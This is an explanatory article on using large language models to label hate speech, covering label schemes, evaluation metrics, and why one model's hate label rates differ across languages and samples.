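# Large language models as hate speech annotators, and why their label rates differ between languages

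## How a language model labels hate speech

Hate speech is language that attacks people because of a group characteristic such as ethnicity, nationality, religion or sexual orientation. Social media companies search for it because their own rules or national laws forbid it, and researchers count it to learn where it appears and whom it targets. Both need people or programs to classify posts. Until the early 2020s, trained staff, paid crowd workers and purpose-built classifiers did most of this work. Researchers and platforms now often use a large language model (LLM), a general-purpose system like the one behind ChatGPT, trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues.

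An LLM annotator is a large language model instructed to give each post one label from a fixed list. It can label hundreds of thousands of posts in many languages within a few hours, and researchers can then easily calculate the share of posts in each language labeled "hate". That share can be many times higher in one language than in another. Some of the difference may reflect what people write, but some comes from how the researchers collected the posts, how they worded the instructions and how well the model reads each language. Researchers cannot separate these causes using the percentages alone.

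### The three labels

A common scheme has three labels. *Hate* is an attack on a protected group, meaning one defined by a characteristic like those above. A mild example, using an invented nationality, is "Veldians are all thieves, nobody should rent to them." *Offensive* covers abuse or profanity that attacks no protected group, such as "The bloody bus is late again and the driver is an idiot." *Neutral* is everything else, including posts that mention a protected group without attacking it, such as "A Veldian family has moved in next door." Platforms, legislators and researchers disagree about exactly where to draw the lines.

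The split between hateful and offensive language goes back to Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), who objected in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* that earlier detection systems lumped swearing and slurs of every kind together with hate. They collected about 25,000 tweets containing terms from Hatebase, a list of words that internet users had identified as hateful, and had at least three crowd workers label each tweet. They told the workers that an offensive word did not by itself make a tweet hateful. The majority label was hate for 5% of the tweets, offensive for 76% and neither for 16.6%. A filter that treated every listed word as hate would have been wrong about most of these tweets. Because the sample included only tweets with listed words, the percentages are a poor guide to the rates on Twitter as a whole.

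### From prompt to label

For example, a researcher might want a model to label the post "The Veldians upstairs are bloody idiots." People could reasonably disagree about the label, because the post insults particular neighbours but names them by nationality. The researcher writes instructions that define the three classes and ask for a single number: 1 for hate, 2 for offensive, 3 for neutral. A short program joins the instructions and the post into one text, the prompt, and passes it to the model.

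The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, and computes from them a long list of numbers, **h**, that represents patterns in the text. For every token *i* in its vocabulary it also holds a list of learned weights, **w**ᵢ. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, give the next step as

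P(next token = *i* | prompt) = exp(**w**ᵢ · **h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼ · **h**)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to one. Fang and colleagues compare this to a logistic regression with thousands of predictors, except that the model constructs the predictors itself. For labelling, only the probabilities of the tokens "1", "2" and "3" matter. Suppose these are 0.47, 0.42 and 0.11 after rescaling to sum to one.

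A rule then turns the probabilities into a label. A researcher who takes the most probable label would label this post hate, while one who accepts "hate" only above a threshold of 0.5 would label it offensive. The 0.47 is the probability that the model continues the text with "hate", not the probability that the post is hateful. Fang and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

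The probabilities a language model assigns to its labels can be only loosely tied to the truth. In *Toward Generalized Cross-Lingual Hateful Language Detection with Web-Scale Data*, Dang, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) gave 240,647 German, English and Vietnamese web texts to four open models. The prompt allowed two answers, 1 for hateful, offensive, sexist or toxic speech and 2 for neutral speech, and the researchers took the probability of each answer from the model's output. With the same prompt and a threshold of 0.5, Llama3.1-8B marked 0.19% of the texts as hate and Gemma2-9B marked 6.03%, about thirty times as many.

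Dang and colleagues then combined the four models' outputs in three ways. Labelling a text as hate when at least two models did so gave a hate rate of 1.96%, and averaging the models' probabilities gave 1.66%. The third method trained a small classifier on human-labelled datasets to learn how each model's probabilities relate to human judgements, and it gave 1.30%. The web texts in this run had no human labels, so we cannot tell from it which rate is closest to the true one.

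Some set-ups give no usable probability. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on tweets and obtained one label per tweet, with no score. Without a score, a researcher who finds the annotator too strict or too lenient cannot adjust a threshold and has to rewrite the instructions instead.

Newer models also often write out their reasoning before giving a label. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) built to reason about how a written policy applies to a post before giving its conclusion. Reasoning takes computing time, and the model can run out of space before it finishes. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues had models label 25,974 German TikTok comments about immigration. On 136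 of them, the open model Qwen3.5 used up its output limit before reaching a valid answer. A careful report of label rates includes the number of such posts and how they were handled.

### Why researchers and platforms use models

Of the reasons to label with a language model, cost is the easiest to measure. Hakimi and colleagues paid $416 for crowd workers to label 5,000 comments, about eight cents each, and $28 for GPT-5.2 to label all 25,974, about a tenth of a cent each. Neither figure includes the work of designing the guidelines. Fang and colleagues also count staff training and repeated prompt testing as costs, and note that manual labelling can still be cheaper for a small project.

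Speed matters more as the volume of text grows. Each of the four models Dang and colleagues used took four to seven hours to label the 240,647 texts on a single graphics card. By comparison, Tonneau and colleagues organised what they describe as the largest manual annotation effort in hate speech research, which covered 540,000 of the 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022.

Many languages have few human moderators for the amount of content posted in them. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares the number of moderators with the amount of content in each language, using disclosures under the European Union's Digital Services Act. Relative to content, languages spoken mainly in the Global South, including Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic, had on average 55% of English's allocation on YouTube and 7.5% on Twitter/X. LLM annotators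 could help fill this gap, but Tonneau and colleagues found automated detection particularly poor for non-European languages, which include some of those with the fewest moderators.

According to Hakimi and colleagues, LLMs also spare workers psychological harm from hateful material and let researchers revise their guidelines and relabel data quickly. Changing a definition requires new training examples and retraining with a conventional classifier, but only edited instructions with an LLM. However, OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform its policy-reading model.

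*ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) reported the early result that spread the practice of labeling text with language models. The researchers gave 6,183 tweets and news articles to ChatGPT and to crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with the same instructions, and compared both sets of labels with those of trained research assistants. ChatGPT was about 25 percentage points more accurate on average and about thirty times cheaper. It gave the same answer in two runs on 91% of texts, or 97% at a setting that reduces randomness, while two trained annotators agreed on 79%.

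The tasks were relevance, topic, stance and framing, mostly in debates about content moderation, and none involved hate speech. Gilardi and colleagues left performance across languages for later research. Agreement between a model's runs also does not establish that its labels are correct, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

### The closing of the Perspective API

Before LLM annotators, many researchers relied on the Perspective API, a free online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores a text's toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the API's last day of service, offers no direct help with migration and names no successor.

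In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study Jigsaw's Perspective API, and their review is a warning for anyone who now switches to an LLM. Jigsaw defined toxicity as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment likely to drive people out of a discussion. The remark about the bus driver fits that definition and is not hate speech, yet some studies used the toxicity score to measure hate without acknowledging the difference. The score also had no fixed real-world meaning, and researchers chose cutoffs such as 0.7, often without reporting the choice. Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. When other researchers rescored one well-known benchmark with a later version, the number of prompts above the toxicity cutoff fell by 49%. Scores already differed between languages, with one abusive Hindi word scoring 0.10 and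 the same insult in English scoring 0.97.

Hartmann and colleagues judge that no existing tool fully replaces Perspective. Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so reflects that data's definition of toxicity. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. OpenAI's moderation service has thirteen fixed categories, and its model may change without a change of name. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open-weight models from Meta and Google, take the definition from the prompt, so whoever writes the prompt is responsible for the definition. For new work, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible and open-weight models with a recorded version. They ask researchers who use an LLM as judge to publish its prompt and settings. They have also released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts as a fixed record for comparison with older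 studies.

A classifier that scores posts can rank them for human review, an advantage that is lost if a language model gives each post only a single label. On a representative sample of tweets, Tonneau and colleagues found no score cutoff that caught most of the hateful tweets without also flagging many harmless ones. But about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so the ranking was good enough to decide what human reviewers should read first.

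### Measuring an annotator on 1,000 posts

Researchers test an annotator by comparing its labels with those in a gold sample, a set of posts that trained human speakers of the language have labelled. The human labels serve as the reference, even though trained speakers often disagree with each other. The table below uses invented data to compare the two sets of labels for 1,000 posts.

| Human reference | LLM: hate | LLM: offensive | LLM: neutral | Total |
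|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 40 | 8 | 2 | 50 |
| Offensive | 30 | 105 | 15 | 150 |
| Neutral | 10 | 27 | 763 | 800 |
| Total | 80 | 140 | 780 | 1,000 |

The *label rate* for hate is the share of posts that the annotator labels as hate, here 80 of 1,000, or 8%. *Prevalence* is the share that are hateful according to the human reference, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The annotator finds 40 of the 50 hateful posts, so its *recall* is 80%. It also labels 40 of the 950 non-hateful posts as hate, a *false positive rate* of 4.2%. *Precision* is the share of its hate labels that are correct, here 40 of 80, or 50%.

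These quantities fit together in one equation:

label rate = recall × prevalence + false positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

With the numbers above, the share of posts labeled as hate is 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.042 × 0.95 = 0.08. When hate is rare, the second term, the false positives, makes up most of the total. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that 0.29% of tweets were hateful on average across eight languages. If the annotator in the table kept its recall and false positive rate on those tweets, it would label 4.4% of them as hate, fifteen times the true share, and only about one in twenty of those labels would be right. When they tested GPT-5.1 on real tweets, it also had high recall and very low precision. Among the classifiers they examined, the false positives were mainly offensive posts, as in the table.

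The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. In the table, F1 is 0.62 for hate, 0.72 for offensive and 0.97 for neutral. *Macro-F1* is the plain average of the three, 0.77, so the 50 hateful posts count as much as the 800 neutral ones. Overall accuracy can be high even when an annotator misses the rare class. An annotator that labeled every post in the table neutral would have an accuracy of 80% but a macro-F1 of 0.30. The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained had an overall F1 of 0.90, but on hate its precision was 0.44 and its recall 0.61.

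*Kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would give. In the table, the annotator and the reference agree on 908 of the 1,000 posts (0.908). If each had assigned labels at random, at its own rates, they would still have agreed on 0.05 × 0.08 + 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.80 × 0.78 = 0.649 of the posts. Cohen's kappa, the version for two annotators, divides the improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible: (0.908 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649) = 0.74. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups. A kappa of zero means agreement is no better than chance, and one means it is perfect. Hakimi and colleagues report that, on the German TikTok comments, an expert and the majority of the crowd workers reached a kappa of 0.73, but pairs of individual crowd workers averaged only 0.47.

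## A worked case: one model's labels in four languages

Label rates are hard to interpret when nobody has checked the labels against a gold sample, as with the web texts that Dang and colleagues labelled. In one set of 45,940 texts, the open model Qwen2.5-14B labelled 33.9% of the English texts as hate, against 12.6% of the German, 11.0% of the Spanish and 6.9% of the Vietnamese. In a larger set from the same web crawl, the same model labelled only 2.0% of the English texts as hate, the lowest rate of the three languages present. Dang and colleagues wanted training data and drew no conclusions about which language is more hateful. Anyone who used these rates to compare languages would reach opposite conclusions about English depending on the set.

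### Web texts, four models and one prompt

The texts come from OpenWebSearch.eu, a European project that crawls and indexes the web for public use. Dang and colleagues wanted conversational text, so they kept only pages whose address contained a word such as "thread", "forum", "reply" or "post" and whose code declared one of ten content types. These types include forum posts and comments, but also articles, blogs and reviews. The filter contained no hateful words. It yielded about 6 million English texts, 3 million each in German and Spanish, and 500,000 in Vietnamese, from which the researchers drew about 2 million for language models to label.

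The reported labels cover two sets of texts. The larger set, called the pool here, has 125,617 German, 108,375 English and 6,655 Vietnamese texts, and none in Spanish. The smaller set has 45,940 texts across all four languages.

Mistral-7B, Llama3.1-8B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B all labelled the pool. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of learned weights. These models date from 2023 and 2024 and are much weaker than the best ones now available. Only Qwen labelled the smaller set.

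The published prompt is in English whatever the language of the text, and it contains no examples or definitions. It allows two answers, and answer 1 stands for "Hate/Offensive/Sexism/Toxic/Political/COVID-related Hate Speech", which covers both hate and offensive language in the sense used here. The list is ambiguous, since a model could take "Political" to mean political hate speech or political speech of any kind. Some of its terms seem to follow the topics of the human-labelled datasets in the study, which include collections about sexism, COVID-19 and a US election.

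### Qwen's labels in the smaller set

| Language | Texts | Neutral | Hate | Offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11,635 | 4,043 (34.7%) | 3,943 (33.9%) | 3,649 (31.4%) |
| German | 26,084 | 22,702 (87.0%) | 3,284 (12.6%) | 98 (0.4%) |
| Vietnamese | 6,871 | 6,341 (92.3%) | 474 (6.9%) | 56 (0.8%) |
| Spanish | 1,350 | 1,143 (84.7%) | 149 (11.0%) | 58 (4.3%) |

A quarter of the texts are in English, but they received half of the hate labels and about 95% of the offensive labels. These differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance, since even for Spanish, which has the fewest texts, the margin of error on the hate rate would be only about 1.7 percentage points if the texts were a random sample.

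Like the totals, the balance between the two non-neutral labels varies surprisingly between languages. Among the texts that Qwen did not label neutral, it chose "offensive" for 48% in English, 28% in Spanish, 11% in Vietnamese and 3% in German. A set with more abuse would normally have more of both labels, so a shift this large suggests that either the kind of abuse differs between languages or Qwen divides the labels differently. The first explanation seems unlikely for German, because it would mean that German internet users hardly ever insult anyone without attacking a protected group. Qwen may have labelled ordinary German insults as hate or as neutral, and the counts fit both possibilities. Either error would make the German offensive rate too low, but only the first would also make the hate rate too high.

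### The same model on the larger pool

Each model's hate rate is the share of texts in the pool for which it gave answer 1 a probability above 0.5. The last three rows of the table combine the four models using the methods described earlier: a vote, an average and a small classifier trained on human labels.

| Annotator | German | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 8.41% | 3.25% | 6.40% |
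| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.69% | 1.96% | 3.56% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.43% | 1.60% | 2.48% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.21% | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| At least two votes | 2.37% | 1.45% | 2.42% |
| Average probability | 1.98% | 1.27% | 1.89% |
| Trained classifier | 1.57% | 0.94% | 2.01% |

Gemma flagged forty times as many German texts as Llama did. The gap is wider in Vietnamese, where the percentages imply about 426 texts for Gemma and two for Llama. The models also rank the languages differently. Vietnamese ranks first for Qwen and last for Llama, while German ranks first for Gemma. Combining the models does not settle the order, because averaging puts German slightly ahead of Vietnamese while the trained classifier puts Vietnamese clearly ahead.

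A fair comparison with the pool combines Qwen's hate and offensive labels in the smaller set, because answer 1 in the pool covers both. Counted this way, Qwen flagged 65.3% of the English texts in the smaller set, 33 times its rate in the pool. It flagged 13.0% of the German texts, about five times the pool rate, and 7.7% of the Vietnamese texts, about twice the pool rate. Whatever changed between the two sets affected English far more than the other languages.

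### One equation and three explanations

The equation from the 1,000-post example applies to each language separately:

label rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, use the same equation at Pinterest, where a language model labels a daily sample of what users saw. They add that the equation holds in this simple form if the error rates are roughly the same for all items.

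For the web texts, only the label rate on the left-hand side is known. Each language has three unknowns on the right, and many combinations of them give the same label rate. Suppose that 5% of the texts in the smaller set were truly hateful in each of English and German, and that Qwen found 80% of those in each language. A false positive rate of 31% in English and 9% in German would then produce the reported hate rates. Equal error rates and a large difference in prevalence would also produce them.

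Three things can change the quantities on the right:

- *The texts sampled.* A set with more hateful texts has a higher prevalence. A set with many angry but harmless texts may also have a higher false positive rate, because those texts are easier to mistake for hate.
- *The question asked.* The wording affects how readily the model answers "hate". It also affects prevalence, since a broader definition makes more texts count as hateful.
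- *The model's reading of the language.* A model that misses slang, irony or coded insults in Vietnamese will have a lower recall there. One that reacts to isolated swear words will have a higher false positive rate.

The pool data allow one firm conclusion about these explanations. Suppose a model had the same recall and the same false positive rate in languages A and B. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

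label rate in A − label rate in B = (recall − false positive rate) × (prevalence in A − prevalence in B)

Any annotator better than chance has a recall above its false positive rate, so the first bracket is positive. The language with more hate would then get the higher label rate, whichever model did the labelling. But Gemma's label rate was 2.0 percentage points higher for German than for Vietnamese, while Qwen's was 0.9 points higher for Vietnamese. Both differences are larger than chance would normally produce in samples of this size. Both models were given the same texts and question, so at least one of them must have error rates that differ between German and Vietnamese. The cause could be the language itself or the topics people discuss in it.

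### How the texts in the smaller set were chosen

Dang and colleagues do not explain how they selected the 45,940 texts. The set cannot simply be part of the pool, because it has more Vietnamese texts than the pool does and includes Spanish texts, which the pool lacks.

The models' probabilities suggest that the smaller set was not an ordinary sample of the pool. Qwen's average probability of hate was 0.024 in the pool and 0.451 in the smaller set, and Gemma's average rose from 0.080 to 0.527. The simplest explanation is that the researchers picked texts with high scores, perhaps from the 2 million set aside for labelling. But they list filtering for hateful content as something to investigate in future work, which suggests they had not already done it.

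A rough calculation shows how strong the selection would have to be. If fewer than one in ten English texts in the pool were hateful or offensive, Qwen's false positive rate there was at most about 2.2%, because it flagged only 1.96% of all English texts in the pool. At the same false positive rate, at least 64% of the English texts in the smaller set must truly have been hateful or offensive. A filter that looks for words like "forum" in web addresses would not produce such a collection. Either somebody selected for abuse, much more heavily in English than in German, or Qwen's error rates were very different in the smaller set.

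Differences in the actual prevalence of hate speech are unlikely to explain the English figure, since Tonneau and colleagues found relatively little hate in English on Twitter compared with the other languages they studied.

Some texts may also be tagged with the wrong language. Dang and colleagues found that a model given extra training on the German web texts improved on English and Vietnamese tests, and they suggest that the German crawl contains pages in other languages. The German label counts may therefore include texts that are not in German.

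### Two labels in the prompt, three in the results

The published prompt allows two answers, but the results for the smaller set have three labels. Qwen must have received a different prompt or the third label must have come from some other step, and the paper describes neither.

The probabilities also point to a mismatch. Qwen labelled 25.5% of the texts in the smaller set as hate or offensive. Even if all of these had a hate probability of 1, the texts it labelled neutral would need to average 0.26 for the overall average to reach 0.451. In the pool, the average over all texts was a tenth of that. So either the smaller set contained many borderline cases, or the probabilities and the labels came from different prompts.

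Changes of this kind can shift label rates substantially. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave 3,000 English tweets to seven models in twelve task designs. They kept the definitions fixed and varied whether the model judged hate and offensive language together or separately, whether it saw tweets singly or in batches of six, and whether it also had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labelled hate ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across the 84 combinations of model and design. Much of this variation came from the choice of model, with GPT-5.4 averaging 18.6% and GPT-4o-mini 39.8%. But asking about offensive language and then hate in the same prompt raised the average hate rate by 2.3 percentage points compared with asking separately, and batching lowered the average rate of offensive labels by 5.9 points.

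Those changes did not alter the definitions. Moving from two labels to three changes the task more, because the model must now distinguish hate from offensive language. Ferrara (2026), in *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals*, reports a related problem from a study of comments in Singapore. Using one prompt to label hate, its moral content and the threat it invoked inflated the number of hate labels, so Ferrara split the task into separate prompts.

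Using the same prompt for every language can still cause differences between them if the prompt's effect depends on the language. Ghorbanpour, Dementieva and Fraser (2025) tested several multilingual models and found that each language often needs its own way of prompting for the best results. English instructions that don't define the boundary between "hate" and "offensive" could work tolerably on English texts but poorly on German ones, which would fit the near absence of offensive labels in German. Nobody has tested this on the 45,940 texts.

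### How well the models read each language

Dang and colleagues also tested Qwen on sixteen human-labelled datasets before giving it any extra training. The scores are the study's only direct evidence of its skill in each language. With hate and offensive language merged, its macro-F1 was 69.4% in English, 71.7% in German, 71.9% in Vietnamese and 43.7% in Spanish. By these scores, Qwen did about as well in German and Vietnamese as in English, so poor comprehension looks like a weak explanation for the gap in label rates between English and German.

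The scores are only roughly comparable between languages, though, because each language has its own datasets with their own definitions. In English alone, scores range from 39.8% on a COVID-19 dataset to 84.9% on the tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected in 2017, while Vietnamese has only one dataset. Similar scores also do not imply similar label rates, because two annotators can have the same macro-F1 while one flags too much and the other too little.

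The threshold matters too. For these tests, Dang and colleagues set it at the average hate probability that the model gave, rather than at 0.5. On the Spanish-language dataset Chileno, where 6% of texts are hateful, Qwen labelled only 32.6% of texts correctly. Missed hate can account for at most 6% of the texts, so Qwen must have flagged about two thirds of the harmless ones. Yet it labelled just 11.0% of the Spanish web texts as hate, so a score obtained at one threshold is a poor guide to label rates at another.

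Ferrara's data help to explain why Gemma flags more of the web texts than Qwen does. On 211 difficult comments that humans had labelled, Gemma-2-9B had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.43, and Qwen2.5-14B had 0.65 and 0.52. Dividing recall by precision shows that Gemma flagged 2.0 comments for each one that humans had labelled hateful, and Qwen flagged 1.3, so Gemma applied the label more readily there too.

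Ferrara also compared languages on a separate sample of 89 comments. A Qwen2.5 model agreed with the human labels at a kappa of 0.68 for English, 0.56 for Malay and 0.40 for Chinese. Ferrara attributes the weak Chinese result to the model family being centred on English, which is surprising because Qwen is made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Insults lost in translation may also explain the result, since the study used machine translations into English as the common text for labelling. The differences are also uncertain because there were only about thirty comments per language.

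Because the eight models' labels differed so much, Ferrara treated absolute hate rates as unreliable and relied on relative patterns, such as which groups the hate targets. For the web texts, languages still can't be compared this way, because even their ranking by hate rate varies from model to model.

### Reruns that would separate the causes

Some of the missing information may be available without a new experiment. Dang and colleagues link to a public code repository, HateOWS, which they say includes the annotation prompts, the training scripts and the labelled data. It is the place to look for the three-label prompt, the rule that selected the 45,940 texts, and the web address and probabilities for each text. The page for one of the released models still had the default template in place of a description when nielsr, a staff member at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, wrote *Update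 model card with paper, repository links and metadata*.

The most useful experiment is to swap the prompts. Qwen would label the smaller set with the published two-label prompt, and a random sample of the pool with the three-label prompt. If it still flags about 65% of the English texts in the smaller set, the difference between the sets comes from the texts; if the figure falls towards 2%, it comes from the prompt. A result in between would mean both contribute, and the labels on the pool sample would help to show how much.

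To remove the effect of selection, a researcher can draw the same number of texts at random from each language in the original crawl. The samples need to be large because flagged texts are rare. With 3,000 texts per language, the margin of error on the gap between Qwen's English and German rates in the pool would be about 0.8 percentage points, slightly more than the gap itself. With 10,000, it would be about 0.4. Random samples still don't separate real differences in prevalence from differences in how the model reads each language. Translating the same texts into each language, and having speakers check that the insults are still insulting, would hold the content fixed while the language changes.

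Reiter and colleagues' study design shows how to combine these tests. They ran every model with every task design on the same tweets, so they could tell whether a change in task design had the same effect on each model. The effects often differed. Batching, for example, raised the hate rate in three models and lowered it in four, so a test of one model would have given a misleading rule for the others. Applying this study design to the web texts means running all four models with both prompts on the same 10,000 texts per language. At the speeds Dang and colleagues report, the resulting 320,000 labels would take less than eight hours on the graphics card they used.

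Reiter and colleagues also repeated each combination three times. Most models were consistent, with a median Fleiss' kappa of 0.91 between runs, but kappa for Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 0.19 to 0.80 depending on the design. Their models produced answers with some randomness, which Dang and colleagues largely avoided for the pool by reading the probabilities directly. But repeating a run is no substitute for changing the design. When Reiter and colleagues changed the design and kept the model, median agreement fell to 0.76, and agreement with the majority of human annotators was only 0.54.

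These reruns can show why the rates differ, but not which rate is right. To determine that, speakers of each language have to label a random sample of the texts. The sample has to include many texts that Qwen labeled neutral, because any hate speech it missed is among them.

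## Choosing the posts: how sampling sets the share of hate in each language

Even with human labels, hate rates from two datasets are hard to compare if their creators found the posts in different ways, because the difference mostly reflects the collection methods. In the Chilean Spanish dataset on which Dang and colleagues tested Qwen, 6% of the texts are hateful. In the English tweets that Davidson and colleagues collected, 83% of those with a majority label are hateful or offensive, which Dang and colleagues treated as one class. This gap doesn't show that English speakers are more abusive than Chileans, because the English tweets all contain words from a list of hateful terms, and most of the 83% are offensive but not hateful.

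### One day of tweets in eight languages

A random sample gives every post the same chance of selection, so its share of hate estimates the share in the whole collection. Tonneau and colleagues drew from an unusually complete collection of every public tweet from one day in September 2022. Their source saved each tweet about ten minutes after it was posted, so moderators had little time to remove anything first.

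They took 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages and another 30,000 from each of four countries where English is the main language on Twitter. They added 15,000 tweets per language and country with a chance of selection proportional to early likes, replies and shares, for a total of 540,000. Three trained annotators labelled each tweet under Twitter's own hate policy of the time. The random samples gave these results:

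| Language | Hateful tweets in 30,000 | Prevalence | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 181 | 0.60% | 0.52–0.70% |
| Turkish | 151 | 0.50% | 0.43–0.59% |
| Spanish | 97 | 0.32% | 0.27–0.39% |
| Arabic | 76 | 0.25% | 0.20–0.32% |
| German | 74 | 0.25% | 0.20–0.31% |
| English | 58 | 0.19% | 0.15–0.25% |
| Indonesian | 37 | 0.12% | 0.09–0.17% |
| Portuguese | 32 | 0.11% | 0.08–0.15% |

Hate was nearly six times as common in French as in Portuguese, a far larger difference than chance would explain. The order of languages with similar rates is less certain, since the intervals for French and Turkish overlap, as do those for Arabic, German and English. The intervals account only for random sampling error, not for disagreement among the annotators, which was considerable in some languages, or the possibility that a different day's news would have changed the order.

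Rates also differ between countries that share a language. The Indian sample had 167 hateful tweets in 30,000 (0.56%), about three times the 52 in the American sample. The Kenyan sample had 59 and the Nigerian sample 51. The researchers seem to have selected these tweets by the location in users' profiles, so the Indian sample may include some in Hindi or other languages. If its rate is typical of English tweets from India, an English sample drawn equally from India and the United States would be about 0.37% hateful, and English would rank above Spanish.

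These rates also depend on which groups the definition protects. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study of tweets from the same day, also counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hate. Under that definition, 1.0% of German tweets were hateful, four times the later figure, and two thirds of that hate was political. The English rate was 0.4%, about twice the later figure. A comparison should therefore not mix figures from the two studies.

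The HateDay annotators also labelled offensive tweets, and found more of them than hateful ones in every language and country. The ratio of offensive to hateful tweets ranged from 2.5:1 in French to 19:1 in Portuguese, so a language with little hate can still have many offensive tweets. In the smaller set of web texts, Qwen labelled more texts hateful than offensive in all four languages, most extremely in German. This makes it more likely that Qwen labelled ordinary German insults as hate rather than as neutral.

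### How other ways of collecting posts change the share

Random sampling requires a lot of labeling when hate is this rare. At the rates above, a researcher who wants 100 hateful examples has to label about 17,000 French tweets or 94,000 Portuguese ones. With three annotators per tweet, each reading 100 tweets an hour, that takes about 500 hours for French and 2,800 for Portuguese. Most dataset creators therefore look for posts where they expect to find hate.

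**Keywords.** Davidson and colleagues selected tweets with a word list, and 5% of the resulting set was hateful. That is about 26 times the share in the random English sample, although the definitions and years differ. More explicit search terms do not guarantee a better yield. To check whether moderation had removed tweets early, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day's tweets for nine phrases, in four languages, that call for killing members of a protected group. They read all 90 matches and judged only five to be real violent hate. Their random samples imply that users posted about 11,000 violent hateful tweets in the eight languages that day, so the search missed nearly all of them. A longer list would find more, but it would still miss hate that uses none of the listed words.

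**Hostile accounts.** People who post one hateful tweet tend to post more. Tonneau and colleagues ran classifiers, mainly the Perspective API, on the other tweets that users in their samples had posted that day. For users whose sampled tweet was hateful, the classifiers flagged an average of 27% of the other tweets as hate, compared with 11% for users whose sampled tweet was neutral. Because hate is so rare, most of these flags must be false, so the percentages don't measure how common hate is. But the gap suggests that collecting tweets from such accounts would raise the share of hate, or at least of abuse that resembles it. The dataset would also reflect the habits and favourite targets of relatively few people.

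Selecting posts by topic affects both how much hate a sample contains and what kind. In the HateDay data, attacks on religious groups made up 41% of the hate in the Indian sample and none of it in the Kenyan sample. A search for posts about religion would therefore find much of the hate in India but miss all of it in Kenya. A search for political posts would also distort a comparison between German and Arabic, because political hate was common in German and absent in Arabic.

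**Model scores.** Researchers can also score a large collection of posts with a classifier and then label those with the highest scores. In the 2026 study, the top 3.2% of tweets by score contained about half of the hateful tweets. A sample from that group would be about 4.5% hateful, compared with 0.29% for all tweets.

Sampling the posts a classifier scores highest raises the share of hate more in languages where the classifier works better. In HateDay, the top-scored tenth of tweets contained 70% to 90% of the hate in most languages but only 40% in Turkish. In most languages, the share of hate in that tenth was therefore seven to nine times the share in the whole collection, compared with four times in Turkish. Comparing top-scored samples would make Turkish look less hateful than it is. Hateful tweets outside the top 1% were more often about politics or gender than those inside it, and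 annotators disagreed about them more often.

Model-scored samples can even change the mix of language varieties in a dataset. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of Nigerian Twitter by some of the same researchers, compares a random set of tweets with sets built by stratified sampling, which draws from chosen groups of tweets, and active learning, in which a model picks the next tweets for people to label. Tweets that mix English with Nigerian Pidgin made up 1.5% of the random set and 11% of the others, while the share in Pidgin alone fell from 7.3% to 3.6%. An annotator that has trouble reading mixed-language tweets would look worse on the non-random sets, even with the same skill.

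An LLM that returns only a label can still rank posts if researchers run it several times on each one. *NaijaHate* asked GPT-3.5 about each tweet five times, with some randomness in its answers, and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. This method gives only six possible scores and costs five times as much as a single run.

Posts that draw reactions reach more people, so a sample weighted by engagement comes closer to what users see. It can also change how languages rank by share of hate. A table on violent hate by Tonneau and colleagues covers 214 hateful German tweets from the random and engagement-weighted samples combined, compared with 74 in the random sample alone. For Turkish, the figures are 192 and 151. If the table includes every hateful tweet, about 0.9% of the engagement-weighted sample was hateful in German and 0.3% in Turkish. Weighting by engagement would then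 move German from the middle of the ranking to the top, and Turkish from second place to last.

**Posts written for the dataset.** Some datasets contain posts that people or programs wrote specifically for them, often to fool a classifier. *From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 75 hate speech datasets in eight languages and classed 11 as synthetic. The organisers of such a dataset choose its share of hate. If they ask for equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts in every language, half the posts in each language will be hateful.

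### The same annotator at different prevalences

The share of hate in a sample also affects how accurate an annotator appears. Suppose an annotator had a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% in every language. In 10,000 random French tweets, about 60 are hateful. The annotator would find 54 of them and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,940 harmless tweets, so 54 of its 153 hate labels would be correct, a precision of 35%. In 10,000 random Portuguese tweets, about 11 are hateful. The annotator would find 10 and wrongly flag 100 others, a precision of 9%.

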